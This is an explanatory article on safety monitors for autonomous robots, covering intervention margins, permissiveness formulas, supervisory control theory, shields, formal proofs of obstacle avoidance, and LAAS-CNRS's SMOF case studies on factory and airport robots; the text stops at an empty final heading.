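# Restricting what a robot can do in order to guarantee its safety

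## How a safety monitor takes abilities away from a robot

A safety monitor is a separate component that observes a robot and intervenes before the robot reaches a dangerous state. The rest of the software, called the main controller, plans routes, interprets camera images and commands the motors to carry out the robot's tasks. Its designers do not rely on it for safety. The monitor's only job is to prevent harm, and it can brake the wheels, lock a gripper or cut the power regardless of what the main controller commands. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) lists many other names for the idea in robotics, including "safety bag", "guardian agent" and "emergency layer". LAAS-CNRS, a French public research laboratory, describes a method in *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* that has produced monitor rules for a factory robot, an airport maintenance robot and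 a robot that feeds livestock.

A monitor makes a robot safe by preventing some of the actions it could otherwise take. These include harmless actions as well as dangerous ones, and may include a few that the owner bought the robot to perform.

### Why a second, simpler device

Developers also try to make the main controller itself safe, but Masson explains that they cannot rely on succeeding. A full model of an autonomous robot is usually unavailable or hard to build, there are infinitely many situations to analyse, and the software does not always behave the same way twice. In July 2016, a Knightscope patrol robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley drove into a toddler who had fallen to the ground and whom it did not detect. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) adds that new dependability problems arise when a car or a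 surgical robot acts on the predictions of a neural network.

*Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking* (Machin, Dufossé and colleagues, 2014) leaves a robot's complex software as it is and makes safety depend on a device simple enough to verify. It does so because developers can hardly hope to remove every fault from the complex software, and tests cannot cover the range of situations the robot will meet.

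The monitor also has to be independent of the main controller, or a fault in the controller could disable both. Machin and colleagues ask for separate sensors, computation and means of intervention. Existing robots meet this standard to different degrees. Masson describes a tour-guide robot that worked for five months with a monitor on separate hardware, and another robot whose monitor shared the controller's view of the world and so could share its errors.

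Simplicity also limits the monitor. Safety mechanisms inside the main controller can use everything the controller has computed, and Masson grants that they are more powerful at detecting and recovering from faults than an independent monitor. The independent monitor is a last barrier with few sensors and few ways to act. If its observations are too coarse to distinguish a harmless approach from a dangerous one, it has to intervene early, which can keep the robot from reaching states that its task requires.

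### Observations, invariants and interventions

The monitor's observations are the quantities it can read, such as a speed, a distance to an obstacle, or whether an arm is folded. Each combination of their values is a state of the robot that the monitor can distinguish. An invariant is a condition on these quantities that must always hold, such as "the speed stays below a maximum". Engineers derive invariants from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for what could go wrong, and keep those that the monitor can check and enforce.

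Any state that violates an invariant is catastrophic. Machin and colleagues assume that the damage is then immediate and irreversible, so intervening afterwards is useless. They therefore divide the acceptable states into warning states, which are one step away from a catastrophic state, and safe states, in which the robot operates without constraint. Every path from a safe state to a catastrophic one must pass through a warning state, because that is where the monitor acts.

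The monitor can intervene through an action, which changes something, such as applying the brakes, or through an interlock, which prevents a change, such as locking a gripper so that it cannot close. Each intervention has an effect and may have preconditions. Locking the wheels, for example, requires the robot to be standing still already. A strategy assigns interventions to the warning states, and it is safe if it prevents every step from a warning state to a catastrophic one.

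Interventions rarely remove only the transitions that lead to catastrophe. They usually remove some harmless ones too, and Masson attributes the loss of useful states to this imprecision. For example, brakes that stop a robot from speeding up towards its limit may also stop it from driving away from a hazard.

### A margin worked out for a speed limit

An invented delivery robot shows where the numbers come from. Suppose that its speed must never exceed 2.0 m/s, that its motors can accelerate it by at most 1 m/s², and that 0.3 seconds pass between the moment it crosses a threshold and the moment the brakes take hold. Those 0.3 seconds cover both detection and reaction. In the worst case the main controller is accelerating as hard as it can throughout, and the robot gains

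1 m/s² × 0.3 s = 0.3 m/s

before the brakes have any effect. The monitor must therefore trigger them at 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7 m/s. Speeds below 1.7 m/s are safe states, speeds from 1.7 up to 2.0 m/s are warning states, and anything above 2.0 m/s is catastrophic. The margin is 0.3 m/s, and the usable speed is 1.7 m/s.

The calculation follows Masson's rule that a margin must be based on the worst case of the robot's dynamics plus the time the monitor needs to detect and react. It also explains why her precondition for braking is that the robot has only just crossed the threshold. If the monitor first acted at 1.95 m/s, the speed would climb to 2.25 m/s.

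Margins can be much wider than this one. Machin and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a robot that causes harm above 3 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s, so it loses a third of the permitted range. Better engineering narrows margins. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the delivery robot could use 1.9 m/s with its limit unchanged. Some quantities have no margin. For example, a sensor that reports only "folded" or "extended" gives no intermediate reading at which the monitor could react. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems*, an earlier paper on the same approach, explains when a margin exists and proposes an alternative for when none does, using a robotic walking frame as its example.

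### Three different losses

A safety monitor can take three different kinds of ability away from a robot, and a remedy for one loss may do nothing for another. Treating the losses as a single trade-off between safety and performance obscures these differences.

A safety monitor makes some states permanently unreachable. If the delivery robot's monitor blocks every command for more than 1.7 m/s, the robot never travels at 1.8 m/s, even though that speed would not violate any safety requirement. Whether this matters depends on the robot's job. The limit does not hinder a robot that cruises at 1.2 m/s. But an airport robot that measures runway lamps has to work close to them, in what its collision monitor classifies as a warning state, so it could not do its job if the monitor blocked that state.

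The robot loses other functions only when the monitor intervenes. The standard intervention is a stop that lasts until a person comes to restart the robot. This may be a nuisance in a factory with staff nearby, but it can end the mission of a robot in a remote place. According to LAAS-CNRS, existing monitors have tended to offer very few interventions, such as an irreversible power cut. The laboratory developed its method partly to allow temporary interventions that end when the danger has passed.

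Cutting a robot's power is not always the safest choice. Masson cites a 2010 analysis by Malm and colleagues, which found that in most accidents between people and robots, the robot crushes a person against an object. If the robot shuts down at that moment, the person stays trapped.

The remaining kind of loss is that tasks take more time or effort. The delivery robot needs 50 seconds to travel a 100-metre corridor at a steady 2.0 m/s, and about 59 seconds at 1.7 m/s. It can still do everything it could do before, but it makes fewer deliveries in a day.

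### Safety and permissiveness as formulas

To check a strategy by machine, engineers have to write down what they want from it. Machin and colleagues use Computation Tree Logic, a notation for statements about the possible futures of a system. They need only four letters: A means "on every possible future", E means "on at least one possible future", G means "at every moment along that future", and F means "at some moment along that future".

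Safety is then

AG(¬cata)

where "cata" stands for the catastrophic states and "¬" for "not". Read aloud: on every possible future, at every moment, the robot is not in a catastrophic state.

A robot that never moves satisfies this formula for a speed limit, a forbidden area and most other invariants. The exceptions are cases like the trapped person, where standing still is harmful. A monitor that keeps the brakes on permanently therefore correctly solves the safety problem as stated, and an automatic search for safe strategies would not reject it. The robot's usefulness has to be a separate requirement, called permissiveness, which is the extent to which the monitor leaves the robot able to reach the states it needs. *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* adds that such robots operate with little human intervention, so there may be nobody on hand to lift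 an excessive constraint.

Permissiveness comes in two strengths. Let s be a state that the robot needs, such as "moving". Simple permissiveness is

EF s

or, in words: starting from the initial state, there is at least one possible future in which the robot at some moment reaches s. Universal permissiveness is

AG(EF s)

which reads: on every possible future, at every moment, there is still at least one way onward that reaches s. The added AG extends the promise from the starting point to every state the robot can get into, including the states in which an intervention leaves it.

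An emergency stop shows the difference between EF(moving) and AG(EF moving). The robot begins at a standstill with the stop released. In one possible future it drives off and never comes near a limit, so "moving" is reachable from the initial state and EF(moving) is true. In another future it enters a warning state and the monitor triggers the stop, which latches. The robot is at a standstill again, but in a different state from the initial one, since no command from the main controller can now set it moving. This makes AG(EF moving) false, because that formula requires motion to be reachable from every state the robot can get into. EF(moving) stays true, because it concerns only what is possible from the initial state.

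Simple permissiveness therefore allows an irreversible intervention, requiring only that there is at least one path on which the robot reaches the required state first. A robot that stops for good once in ten years can satisfy the formula, and so can one that nearly always stops for good after two metres. If the designer models the person who resets the stop as just another event, AG(EF moving) becomes true again, and the result no longer shows that the robot depends on outside help.

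Even the universal formula is incomplete, because it holds if the robot can pass through a state, whether or not it can stay there. When the delivery robot's monitor brakes at 1.7 m/s, the robot still enters the band up to 2.0 m/s, but only for a fraction of a second. A robot cannot carry out a task in a state that it only passes through, so Machin and colleagues define a stricter property, continuous reachability, which requires that the robot be able to reach a state and stay in it. They report that ensuring safety usually means giving up some permissiveness, particularly continuous reachability.

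None of these formulas measures lost time. In Machin and colleagues' models, a step has no fixed duration, so a robot that needs an hour for each metre can still satisfy AG(EF s). Finding the lost time requires measuring journey times or availability, the share of time in which the robot is able to do its work.

### What "guaranteed" means

When engineers call a strategy guaranteed safe, they normally mean that a model checker, a program that searches every reachable state of a model, has found no path to a catastrophic state. The result holds for the physical robot if the model includes everything the robot can do, the sensors report correctly, and the interventions work as specified.

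Machin and colleagues state these conditions openly. They assume that the whole safety channel is free of faults and that its sensors are perfect, and they rely on redundancy and verification to make this true in practice. They treat braking as effective only up to a maximum slope and a maximum motor torque. The proof for the delivery robot is correct, but only for a level floor. A downward ramp of 5 per cent adds roughly 0.5 m/s² to the robot's acceleration, so it gains 0.45 m/s during the reaction time instead of 0.3. A robot that crossed the threshold at 1.7 m/s then reaches 2.15 m/s.

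Unexpected events are common in hospitals and on motorways, and *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) warns that results from design-time models may not transfer to these settings. Masson describes one response, in which a monitor checks during operation whether the assumptions behind the safety proof still hold. The monitor can detect that the guarantee no longer applies, but the robot still needs a fallback action that works under the new conditions.

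The safety guarantee does not depend on the quality of the main controller, because the model contains every movement that is physically possible. This is the strongest argument for using a monitor, and it is why a learned controller that nobody fully understands can be used with one. Including every possible movement is less helpful for permissiveness, because a state counts as reachable if the robot could physically get there, even if its controller never takes it there.

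Errors in the model also affect safety and permissiveness differently. Suppose the designer forgets to specify that a stationary robot cannot change its distance from a wall. The model then includes movements that no real robot can make. If none of the movements in this larger set leads to catastrophe, none of the real ones does either, so the safety result stands. But the model may show a robot with locked brakes drifting away from the wall and returning to work, when the real robot would stay there until somebody moved it. Machin and colleagues therefore regard strategies from such an incomplete model as safe, but do not trust the model's results on permissiveness.

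## Proofs of how much any safe monitor must forbid

Among the monitors that would keep a given robot safe, there is often one that permits everything any of the others permits. Every safe monitor must block whatever this one blocks, so its restrictions are the minimum needed to guarantee safety. Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham worked out when such a monitor exists. Their *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987) is a founding paper of supervisory control theory.

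### Events that a monitor cannot prevent

The theory models the robot and its surroundings together as an automaton, a finite set of states with events that lead from one state to another. Controllable events are those the monitor can disable, such as the robot driving into a room or closing its gripper. Uncontrollable events are those it cannot, such as a person stepping in the way, the battery running low or a door shutting. The monitor, which Ramadge and Wonham call a supervisor, follows events as they happen and disables some of the controllable ones, leaving the main controller free to choose among the rest.

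Ideally, the monitor would allow every sequence of events that respects the invariants and block all others. *Synthese des Controleurs Optimaux pour les Systemes a Evenements Discrets* (2011), a French paper on computing such monitors, points out that uncontrollable events can make this impossible. If an uncontrollable event can turn an allowed sequence into a forbidden one, the monitor has to stop the sequence earlier, while the robot's actions are still harmless.

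An invented example of a hospital robot shows how far back this can reach. The robot works in a lobby and a storeroom, which are connected only by a corridor with a fire door at each end. The building's alarm system opens and closes the two doors together, and the robot cannot pass through them when they are closed. It must never be in the corridor while they are closed, because people escaping from a fire would run into it in the smoke. The robot can be in three places and the doors can be open or closed, so the automaton has six states. Only the robot's movements are controllable.

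The computation works backwards from the catastrophe:

1. Remove "corridor, doors closed", because it is catastrophic.
2. Remove "corridor, doors open" as well. The doors can close at any moment, and the monitor has no means of preventing it.
3. Keep "lobby, doors open". The only way from there into a removed state is for the robot to enter the corridor, and the monitor can disable that event. The same holds for "storeroom, doors open".
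4. Stop, because no remaining state has an uncontrollable event that leads into a removed one.

A robot standing in the corridor with the doors open harms nobody, but every safe monitor must forbid it. The robot also loses the use of the storeroom, which is safe, because a robot that starts in the lobby can never get there. Only one of the six states was catastrophic, but the robot can now use just two. Masson reports the same difficulty in real designs, where the search for monitor rules sometimes achieves safety only by making the robot too restricted to serve its purposes.

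How much a monitor must forbid depends on what it can do to the robot. In the classical theory it can only disable events, as an interlock does. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) also lets it force events, such as braking. Suppose the alarm sounds ten seconds before the fire doors close and the robot needs at most eight seconds to leave the corridor. A monitor that can force the robot out when the alarm sounds no longer has to forbid the corridor, so the robot can reach the storeroom again. The guarantee now depends on the eight-second limit, so it could fail if a flat tyre slowed the robot.

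### Why there is a single best monitor

The proof that a least restrictive monitor exists is short. Let L be the set of all event sequences that the robot and its surroundings can produce, and K a set of sequences that a designer would like to allow. Write pre(K) for all the beginnings of sequences in K, complete sequences included, and Σᵤ for the uncontrollable events. K is controllable if

pre(K)Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ pre(K)

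Whenever an uncontrollable event could follow the beginning of an allowed sequence, adding that event must still give the beginning of an allowed sequence. The rule "anything except being in the corridor with the doors closed" fails this test because it allows the robot to enter the corridor, and nobody can then stop the doors from closing.

Suppose that K₁ and K₂ are controllable and contain only safe sequences. Any beginning of a sequence in their union comes from K₁ or K₂, say K₁. If an uncontrollable event follows, the extended sequence is still in pre(K₁), because K₁ is controllable, so it is also in pre(K₁ ∪ K₂). The union is therefore controllable, and it is safe because every sequence in it comes from K₁ or K₂. The same reasoning works for any number of sets, so the union of all the safe and controllable sets is itself safe and controllable, and it contains every other such set. *Relative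 Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) calls this set the unique supremal element. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* proves the corresponding result for monitors that can force events.

The best set is empty when the backward removal reaches the robot's starting state. In that case, no monitor can make the robot safe once it is switched on.

The argument also assumes that the monitor can disable each controllable event separately, but on real robots it often cannot. For example, a robot near a wall might be able to accelerate towards it, turn left or turn right, where only the acceleration is dangerous. One available intervention blocks the acceleration and the left turn, and another blocks the acceleration and the right turn. Both make the robot safe, but each blocks a turn that the other permits. No available intervention blocks only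 the acceleration, so the designer has to choose which turn to give up.

### Safe but stuck

If the storeroom had a second entrance, a ramp from the lobby that the robot could roll down but not climb, the monitor computed above would let the robot use it, since nothing dangerous would follow. But the robot could then leave the storeroom only through the corridor, which the monitor forbids, so it would stay there until somebody carried it out.

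In supervisory control theory, this is called blocking. To rule it out, designers mark the states that count as a finished task, such as being back in the lobby, and require that a marked state remain reachable from every state the robot can get into. This requirement is the same as universal permissiveness, AG(EF lobby). To meet it, the computation forbids more, removing the two storeroom states, from which the robot cannot get back, and disabling the ramp. After each such removal, it must repeat the check for uncontrollable events, since one of them may lead into the removed state. It alternates between the two checks until nothing changes.

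A unique best monitor still exists, because every beginning of a run in the union belongs to at least one set in which the robot can finish its task. But whether that monitor is best for the owner depends on what the designer marked as finishing the task. An owner with staff nearby might accept a one-way trip to the storeroom and have someone carry the robot back.

### When the monitor cannot see everything

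These results assume that the monitor observes every event. Real monitors have few sensors, and when they miss events, there may no longer be a unique best solution.

A cleaning robot might spray an alcohol-based disinfectant and also dry floors with a hot-air blower. Each function is harmless alone, but together they could start a fire. The monitor can block either function. If it had sensors for both, the least restrictive rule would be to allow whichever function the main controller starts first and block the other until the first has finished.

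Suppose the monitor has no such sensors. Its readings are the same before the spray starts and while the spray is running, so the monitor cannot allow the blower in one case and block it in the other. It must either always block the blower or always block the spray. Both rules are safe, and each permits something the other forbids. Their union, "spray alone or blower alone", is also safe, but no monitor without the sensors can enforce it, so the proof by union fails at this step.

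A designer can rank the functions and give up the less valuable one, or buy a sensor and keep both. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* instead places a stricter condition on what the monitor has to distinguish. Among the sets that meet this condition, there is a unique largest one, but a monitor outside this class may permit more.

### The largest safe set and the stopping rule

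The same reasoning applies to a moving robot, which has infinitely many states because its position and speed vary continuously. The largest safe set contains every state from which some way of controlling the robot satisfies the invariants for ever, whatever the surroundings do within the assumed limits. If a robot can stay safe from every state in one set and from every state in another, it can stay safe from every state in their union, so a largest set exists. No monitor can guarantee that the invariants will hold from a state outside this set. Engineers can rarely compute the set exactly for a realistic robot, so they use a smaller set that they can prove safe, such as one described by an inequality called a barrier function. Every state they leave out restricts the robot further.

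For a robot that drives straight towards a wall and can only brake, school algebra gives the answer. Let v be its speed, t the time before the brakes take hold and b the deceleration they provide. During the reaction time the robot travels vt. It then needs v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, and covers v²/(2b) in that time. A collision is avoidable only if

clear distance ≥ vt + v²/(2b)

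Solving for v gives the highest permissible speed at a clear distance d:

v = b(√(t² + 2d/b) − t)

A robot with a reaction time of 0.25 s, 1.5 m of clear view and brakes that provide 2 m/s² can safely drive at 2 m/s, because it covers 0.5 m before the brakes act and 1 m while braking. At 2.1 m/s it would need 1.63 m to stop. No safe monitor can therefore permit more than 2 m/s, unless the robot can also steer round the obstacle.

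If the designer is unsure of the minimum braking deceleration and assumes only 1 m/s², the permissible speed drops by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5 m/s. The robot then covers 0.375 m before braking and 1.125 m while braking. If the brakes actually provide 2 m/s², it stops after about 0.94 m and leaves the remaining 0.56 m unused. If the designer can assume 2 m/s², doubling the reaction time to 0.5 s lowers the limit from 2 to about 1.65 m/s, while doubling the clear view to 3 m instead raises it to 3 m/s.

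### Correcting commands while the robot runs

A designer can compute a least restrictive monitor before the robot is switched on. Runtime enforcement has a similar aim but works while the robot operates. Its monitor inspects each action and suppresses, replaces or adds actions where necessary. In *Comparing Controlled System Synthesis and Suppression Enforcement*, Aceto, Cassar and colleagues compare the two approaches for monitors that only suppress actions. They assume, for simplicity, that the monitor can suppress every action. They prove that, for safety properties, both approaches allow the system to perform exactly the same sequences of actions.

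Researchers usually require an enforcing monitor to be sound and transparent. Soundness means that the monitored system satisfies the property, and transparency means that the monitor does not disturb a system that was already behaving correctly. Transparency rules out a monitor that keeps the brakes on permanently, but it is weaker than it sounds. Aceto and colleagues give the example of a server that must not answer twice in a row. Their monitor allows the first answer, suppresses the second, and then suppresses everything else the server does. This monitor is transparent because it never affects a correct server, but it permanently silences a faulty one after a single mistake. On a robot, this would be an irreversible intervention. Transparency therefore does not limit how much a monitor restricts the main controller after a mistake, even though monitors are used because the main controller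 may make mistakes.

In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues address what happens after a mistake. Their shield is a small circuit that corrects the output of a larger design only when necessary, and then as little as possible. They developed it for digital hardware, which has to produce an output at every step, so the shield cannot halt the program or hold an action back until its safety is clear. A moving robot has the same constraint because it keeps rolling while the monitor withholds a command.

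The paper illustrates the idea with traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A shield that always showed red to everyone would satisfy these rules but ignore the design completely. The paper's shield leaves every legal output unchanged. If the farm road has green and the design turns both lights green, the shield can either keep green for the farm road alone or turn both lights red. It cannot determine which was intended, so it tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. Otherwise, a wrong guess could lead it to change outputs that needed no correction.

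The shield also uses backward removal. Bloem and colleagues first compute the winning region, the states from which the system can stay safe whatever inputs arrive. They let the shield intervene as soon as the design is about to leave this region, which can be a step before anything has visibly gone wrong. An optimal shield cannot intervene any earlier.

After a violation, the shield may deviate from the design for at most k consecutive steps. If the design commits another violation during this recovery, the shield may enter a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces safety but no longer tries to keep its deviations small. Bloem and colleagues justify this by assuming that violations are rare, and they also describe a variant without a fail-safe mode. The assumption is reasonable for a well-tested circuit but doubtful for a learned controller that keeps steering towards the same limit.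 A robot with such a controller would remain safe but could lose the guarantee of minimal interference. In the worst case, the time needed to compute a shield also grows exponentially with the number of states in the safety rules, so the method suits a few critical rules better than a long list.

### Putting a number on permissiveness

Set inclusion is the simplest way to compare two monitors. One monitor is more permissive than another if it permits every sequence the other permits, and some more. This comparison requires no judgement about what the sequences are worth, but it leaves many pairs unranked, including the cleaning robot's two monitors.

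Comparing monitors by inclusion also fails to identify a most permissive one when the robot must eventually do something, rather than just be able to do it. Suppose that a robot may take detours but must eventually return to its charger. A monitor that allows at most one detour satisfies this requirement, and so does one that allows at most ten, or a thousand. Raising the limit always gives a more permissive monitor, but the union of all these monitors sets no limit on detours, so under it the robot might never return.

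*Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) measures a strategy by the average number of transitions it blocks per step, or by their average weight if some matter more than others. Parity games are a mathematical model of a system playing against its environment, and they can express requirements that something must eventually happen. If a robot repeats a cycle of four steps and the monitor blocks one option at one of the steps, the average is 0.25. Blocking an option that the robot would meet once a year adds almost nothing to the average.

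Deciding how permissive a strategy can be is provably in the complexity class NP ∩ coNP, so both a "yes" and a "no" have a proof that a computer can check quickly, although finding the proof may take a long time. Dräger and colleagues use a related idea in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, where a controller incurs a penalty for each action it disallows.

Penalties can rank the cleaning robot's monitors even though they block the same number of functions, one each. If the owner sets the penalty at 10 for losing the spray and 2 for losing the blower, the monitor that blocks the blower is better because it has the lower penalty. The best monitor for given penalties can be calculated, but setting the penalties requires a judgement about what the robot is for.

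### What a weaker promise buys back

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves four graded guarantees for wheeled robots. It uses KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about systems combining software decisions with continuous motion. The proofs use symbols for braking power, acceleration and reaction time, so each covers every robot whose values satisfy the stated conditions.

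No robot can be guaranteed never to collide with anything if obstacles can move as they like, because even a robot parked in a corner cannot stop someone from driving into it. In terms of the fire-door example, an uncontrollable event leads to a collision from every state, so the backward removal leaves no states. Mitsch and colleagues therefore weaken the guarantee rather than assume that obstacles behave sensibly. They assume only that obstacles have a known maximum speed.

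Passive safety promises that the robot is at rest before any collision happens. It may still be hit, but it never drives into anything. The required distance for a robot travelling at v, with maximum acceleration A, reaction time ε and obstacles no faster than V, is

distance > v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

The first term is the braking distance, and the second is how far an obstacle can approach while the robot brakes. The last part covers the reaction time, when the robot may still be accelerating at full power as the obstacle approaches. If A and V are zero, the formula reduces to the stopping rule above.

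Passive safety counts a robot as safe even if it pulls out and stops directly in front of an obstacle that can no longer brake in time. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave the obstacle enough room to react and stop. The table compares three guarantees for a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s², reacts within 0.05 s and has 1.25 m of clear space. Mitsch and colleagues give the first two speeds, and the third follows from their formula.

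| Guarantee | Assumption about obstacles | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety: the robot never hits an obstacle | They never move | 1.48 m/s |
| Passive safety: the robot is at rest before any collision | They move at 1 m/s at most | 0.77 m/s |
| Passive friendly safety: the robot also leaves them room to stop | They also react within 0.25 s and brake at 1 m/s² or more | 0.32 m/s |

The task is therefore impossible unless we accept that someone may bump into a stationary robot, in which case the robot can do it at 0.77 m/s. If the robot must also be considerate of the other party, that speed falls by more than half. In a doorway with 0.25 m of clearance, static safety permits 0.61 m/s, but passive safety permits only 0.12 m/s.

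The remaining guarantee, passive orientation safety, makes the robot responsible only for what it can see. Under plain passive safety, an obstacle close behind the robot can force it to stop even when driving on would take it out of danger. Passive orientation safety allows it to drive away, but it must always be able to stop within the area it has already seen. Whoever comes from behind is responsible for not hitting the robot, which suits a road with lanes better than a crowded hall.

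Some restrictions only make the proof easier, and lifting them does not weaken the safety guarantee. The basic proof replaces the robot's curved path with a box around everything it could reach. Under this simplification, a robot circling at 4 m/s with a reaction time of one second needs 4 m of clearance, even if its circle has a circumference of 2 m and never takes it more than about 0.64 m from where it started. Mitsch and colleagues prove the safety of a refined rule that measures the distance to the actual curve and so allows the manoeuvre. Another refinement checks the acceleration the robot has chosen instead of the maximum, so the robot can slow down gently where the basic rule would require full braking.

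Uncertainty has the opposite effect. If the floor might be slippery enough to halve the braking power, the formula for passive safety lowers the 0.77 m/s in the table to about 0.43 m/s. The robot has to keep to this limit on dry floors too, unless it can tell them from slippery ones.

Mitsch and colleagues also prove that their safe robots can get somewhere. One theorem shows that a robot on a straight lane without obstacles reaches a waypoint before a deadline, and it says how long the deadline must be. For a robot that starts from rest with the values above, approaches at 1 m/s and has 10 m to go to the edge of the target area, the deadline must exceed

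1 s + 10 s + 1 s + 0.05 s = 12.05 s

for accelerating, driving, stopping and reacting. This is a proven bound on lost time, which formulas such as AG(EF s) cannot provide. With other traffic present, the proofs need help from the traffic. The robot provably has a way across an intersection only if the crossing obstacle keeps moving at some minimum speed, since an obstacle that parks in the middle could hold it up for ever.

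### What the proofs leave open

These proofs, too, hold only as long as the robot and its surroundings behave as the model assumes. To check this during operation, Mitsch and colleagues propose ModelPlex, which tests whether the change between two successive sets of sensor readings is consistent with the model. If an obstacle has moved faster than the assumed maximum, for example, the check fails and the robot performs a fail-safe action such as stopping. A proof links the check to the model, so the designer does not have to guess which quantities to monitor. But the fail-safe action starts only after the deviation has occurred. If the brakes have weakened, for instance, the check detects this only when the robot needs to brake, and the robot may already be too close to an obstacle to stop in time.

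It is also doubtful that the least restrictive monitor is the most useful one. Such a monitor lets the robot go up to the edge of the safe set, where only a hard intervention can keep it safe. If one monitor permits 2 m/s and another permits 1.5 m/s, a 100-metre trip takes 50 seconds under the first and 67 under the second. But if driving close to the limit triggers one emergency stop per trip, and each stop adds 20 seconds, the robot with the more permissive monitor takes 70 seconds and arrives later. A main controller that slows down before it reaches the limit would reverse this result. Proofs of permissiveness do not take the main controller into account, so they do not show which monitor lets the robot get more work done.

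## Computing monitor rules for a factory robot and an airport robot

The proofs above start from a model that already lists the states, the invariants and the monitor's possible actions. For a real robot, making that list is much of the work, and engineers' choices at this stage can remove some of the robot's abilities before any algorithm runs. LAAS-CNRS's Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF) covers every step from a description of the robot's mission to a set of monitor rules. Its developers applied it to a mobile manipulator from the German company KUKA that carries boxes around a factory among workers, and to a prototype robot from the French company Sterela that measures the brightness of runway lamps at night.

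### From a mission to a list of invariants

SMOF starts with a hazard analysis called HAZOP-UML. Engineers draw the robot's mission in the diagram notation UML, as a sequence of messages between the robot and the people around it. They then combine each element of the diagram with guide words such as "no", "later" and "other than", and ask what would happen if the element deviated in that way. For the airport robot, applying "other than" to "the operator loads a map" gives "the operator loads the wrong map", after which the robot might plan a route through a prohibited area. In *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016) note that if the KUKA robot presents its gripper to a worker later than expected, the worker may no longer be paying attention and the gripper may hit them.

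For the airport robot, Masson examined 1,623 possible deviations and could interpret 226 of them. Of those, 97 had harmful consequences, which she grouped into ten hazards. The monitor handles only four of the ten. Operating rules cover five others (for example, the control tower has to confirm which runway the robot will check), and the mechanical design has to prevent the last, debris on the runway. The analysis of the KUKA robot produced 13 invariants, of which a monitor could handle 7. The remaining hazards need some other protection, and the monitor's guarantee does not cover them.

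There is no set method for turning a hazard into an invariant, so Masson relied on expertise. One airport hazard was that the robot might block the runway during an emergency landing. She rejected the first plan, which was for the robot to drive itself off, because everything from the navigation to the battery charge would have needed certification. Instead, the operator fetches the robot. The operator works in the dark from the end of the runway, so the robot has to report its position. The invariant became that the robot must not move while communication is down, and SMOF returned one strategy for it, a full stop as soon as the link fails.

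An earlier list in LAAS-CNRS's *Case studies* has a milder rule, that the robot must not travel a long distance without communication. This would let the robot finish measuring a lamp during a short dropout, whereas the later rule makes it stop every time. The rule had therefore become less permissive before anyone ran the search.

### A small model for each invariant

SMOF models each invariant separately so that engineers can still check the model by eye. The designer divides every observable quantity into a few classes. For a speed limit, these are class 0 (below the margin), class 1 (within the margin) and class 2 (at or above the limit). The model checker NuSMV generates a state for every combination of classes and initially allows any state to follow any other. The designer then removes whatever is physically impossible, such as speed jumping from class 0 to class 2.

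The designer writes the effect of the brakes as "the speed class does not rise". Preconditions are either static or sequential. A static precondition concerns the present state. For example, a lock that keeps the arm folded works only if the arm is already folded. A sequential precondition concerns the state one step earlier. For the brakes, the speed must have been in class 0.

For the speed limit, the designer writes three lines declaring the speed variable, the catastrophic class and the brakes. SMOF adds the safety formula and, for every non-catastrophic state, the formulas for simple and universal permissiveness. The only warning state is class 1, and the only strategy is to brake there. A person can find that rule without a computer, but the search becomes useful when there are several warning states and several interventions that interact.

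### Searching the possible strategies

With two interventions, the monitor has four options in each warning state: apply neither, only the first, only the second, or both. So n warning states allow 4ⁿ strategies, which is 64 for three warning states and about 4.3 billion for sixteen.

SMOF uses branch and bound to avoid trying every strategy. The algorithm builds a tree in which each level fixes the interventions for one more warning state, and it calls NuSMV to test the partial strategies. It can prune this tree because interventions only remove transitions. If a partial strategy cuts off a state that must stay reachable, no later choice can reconnect it, so the algorithm can drop every strategy that begins the same way.

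Masson describes three variants of the search. The first lists every satisfactory strategy and can filter out those that contain an unnecessary intervention. The second returns all the minimal strategies, in which removing any intervention would break the invariant, along with some that are not minimal. If either of these variants finds nothing, the model has no solution. The third prunes more aggressively and is much faster, but it may discard valid strategies, so the model may still have a solution even if this variant finds none. LAAS-CNRS also tried treating the problem as a game between the monitor and an adversary, but abandoned this approach because it performed too poorly.

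Classical supervisory control would compute a single most permissive monitor. Machin and colleagues object that this gives the designer no way to prefer one state over another. SMOF instead produces a list of strategies, and the designer picks one using criteria such as the number of states in which the robot cannot remain.

### Boxes on the factory robot

The list can also be empty, as it was for one of the KUKA robot's invariants. When the robot carries boxes on its base, it must stay below a speed limit that is lower than its general one, or the boxes may slide off. Machin and colleagues gave the monitor two observations, the robot's speed and whether a box was on the base, and one intervention, applying the brakes.

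The search found no strategy because, in the model, a box could appear on the base at any moment and the monitor could not prevent it. To be safe, the robot would have had to stay below the box limit even with an empty base. The fire doors in the hospital example posed the same problem, with the alarm in place of the box.

Machin and colleagues solved this problem by relying on the factory's service rules, under which only the robot's own arm may put a box on the base. They added an observation of the gripper to the model, along with the assumption that a box must be in the gripper before it can reach the base. A box in the gripper then serves as advance warning, so the monitor has to slow the robot only when a box is in the gripper or on the base. With these changes, the search returned 32 strategies, the simplest of which used only the brakes.

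The robot got its speed back without any new actuator, but the guarantee became narrower. Machin and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer covers a worker who breaks the rule and puts a box on the robot by hand. If that happens while the robot is driving fast, the invariant is already violated by the time the monitor detects the box. Whether this is a good trade depends on how well people in the factory follow the rule, which the model does not represent.

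### Measuring lamps without hitting them

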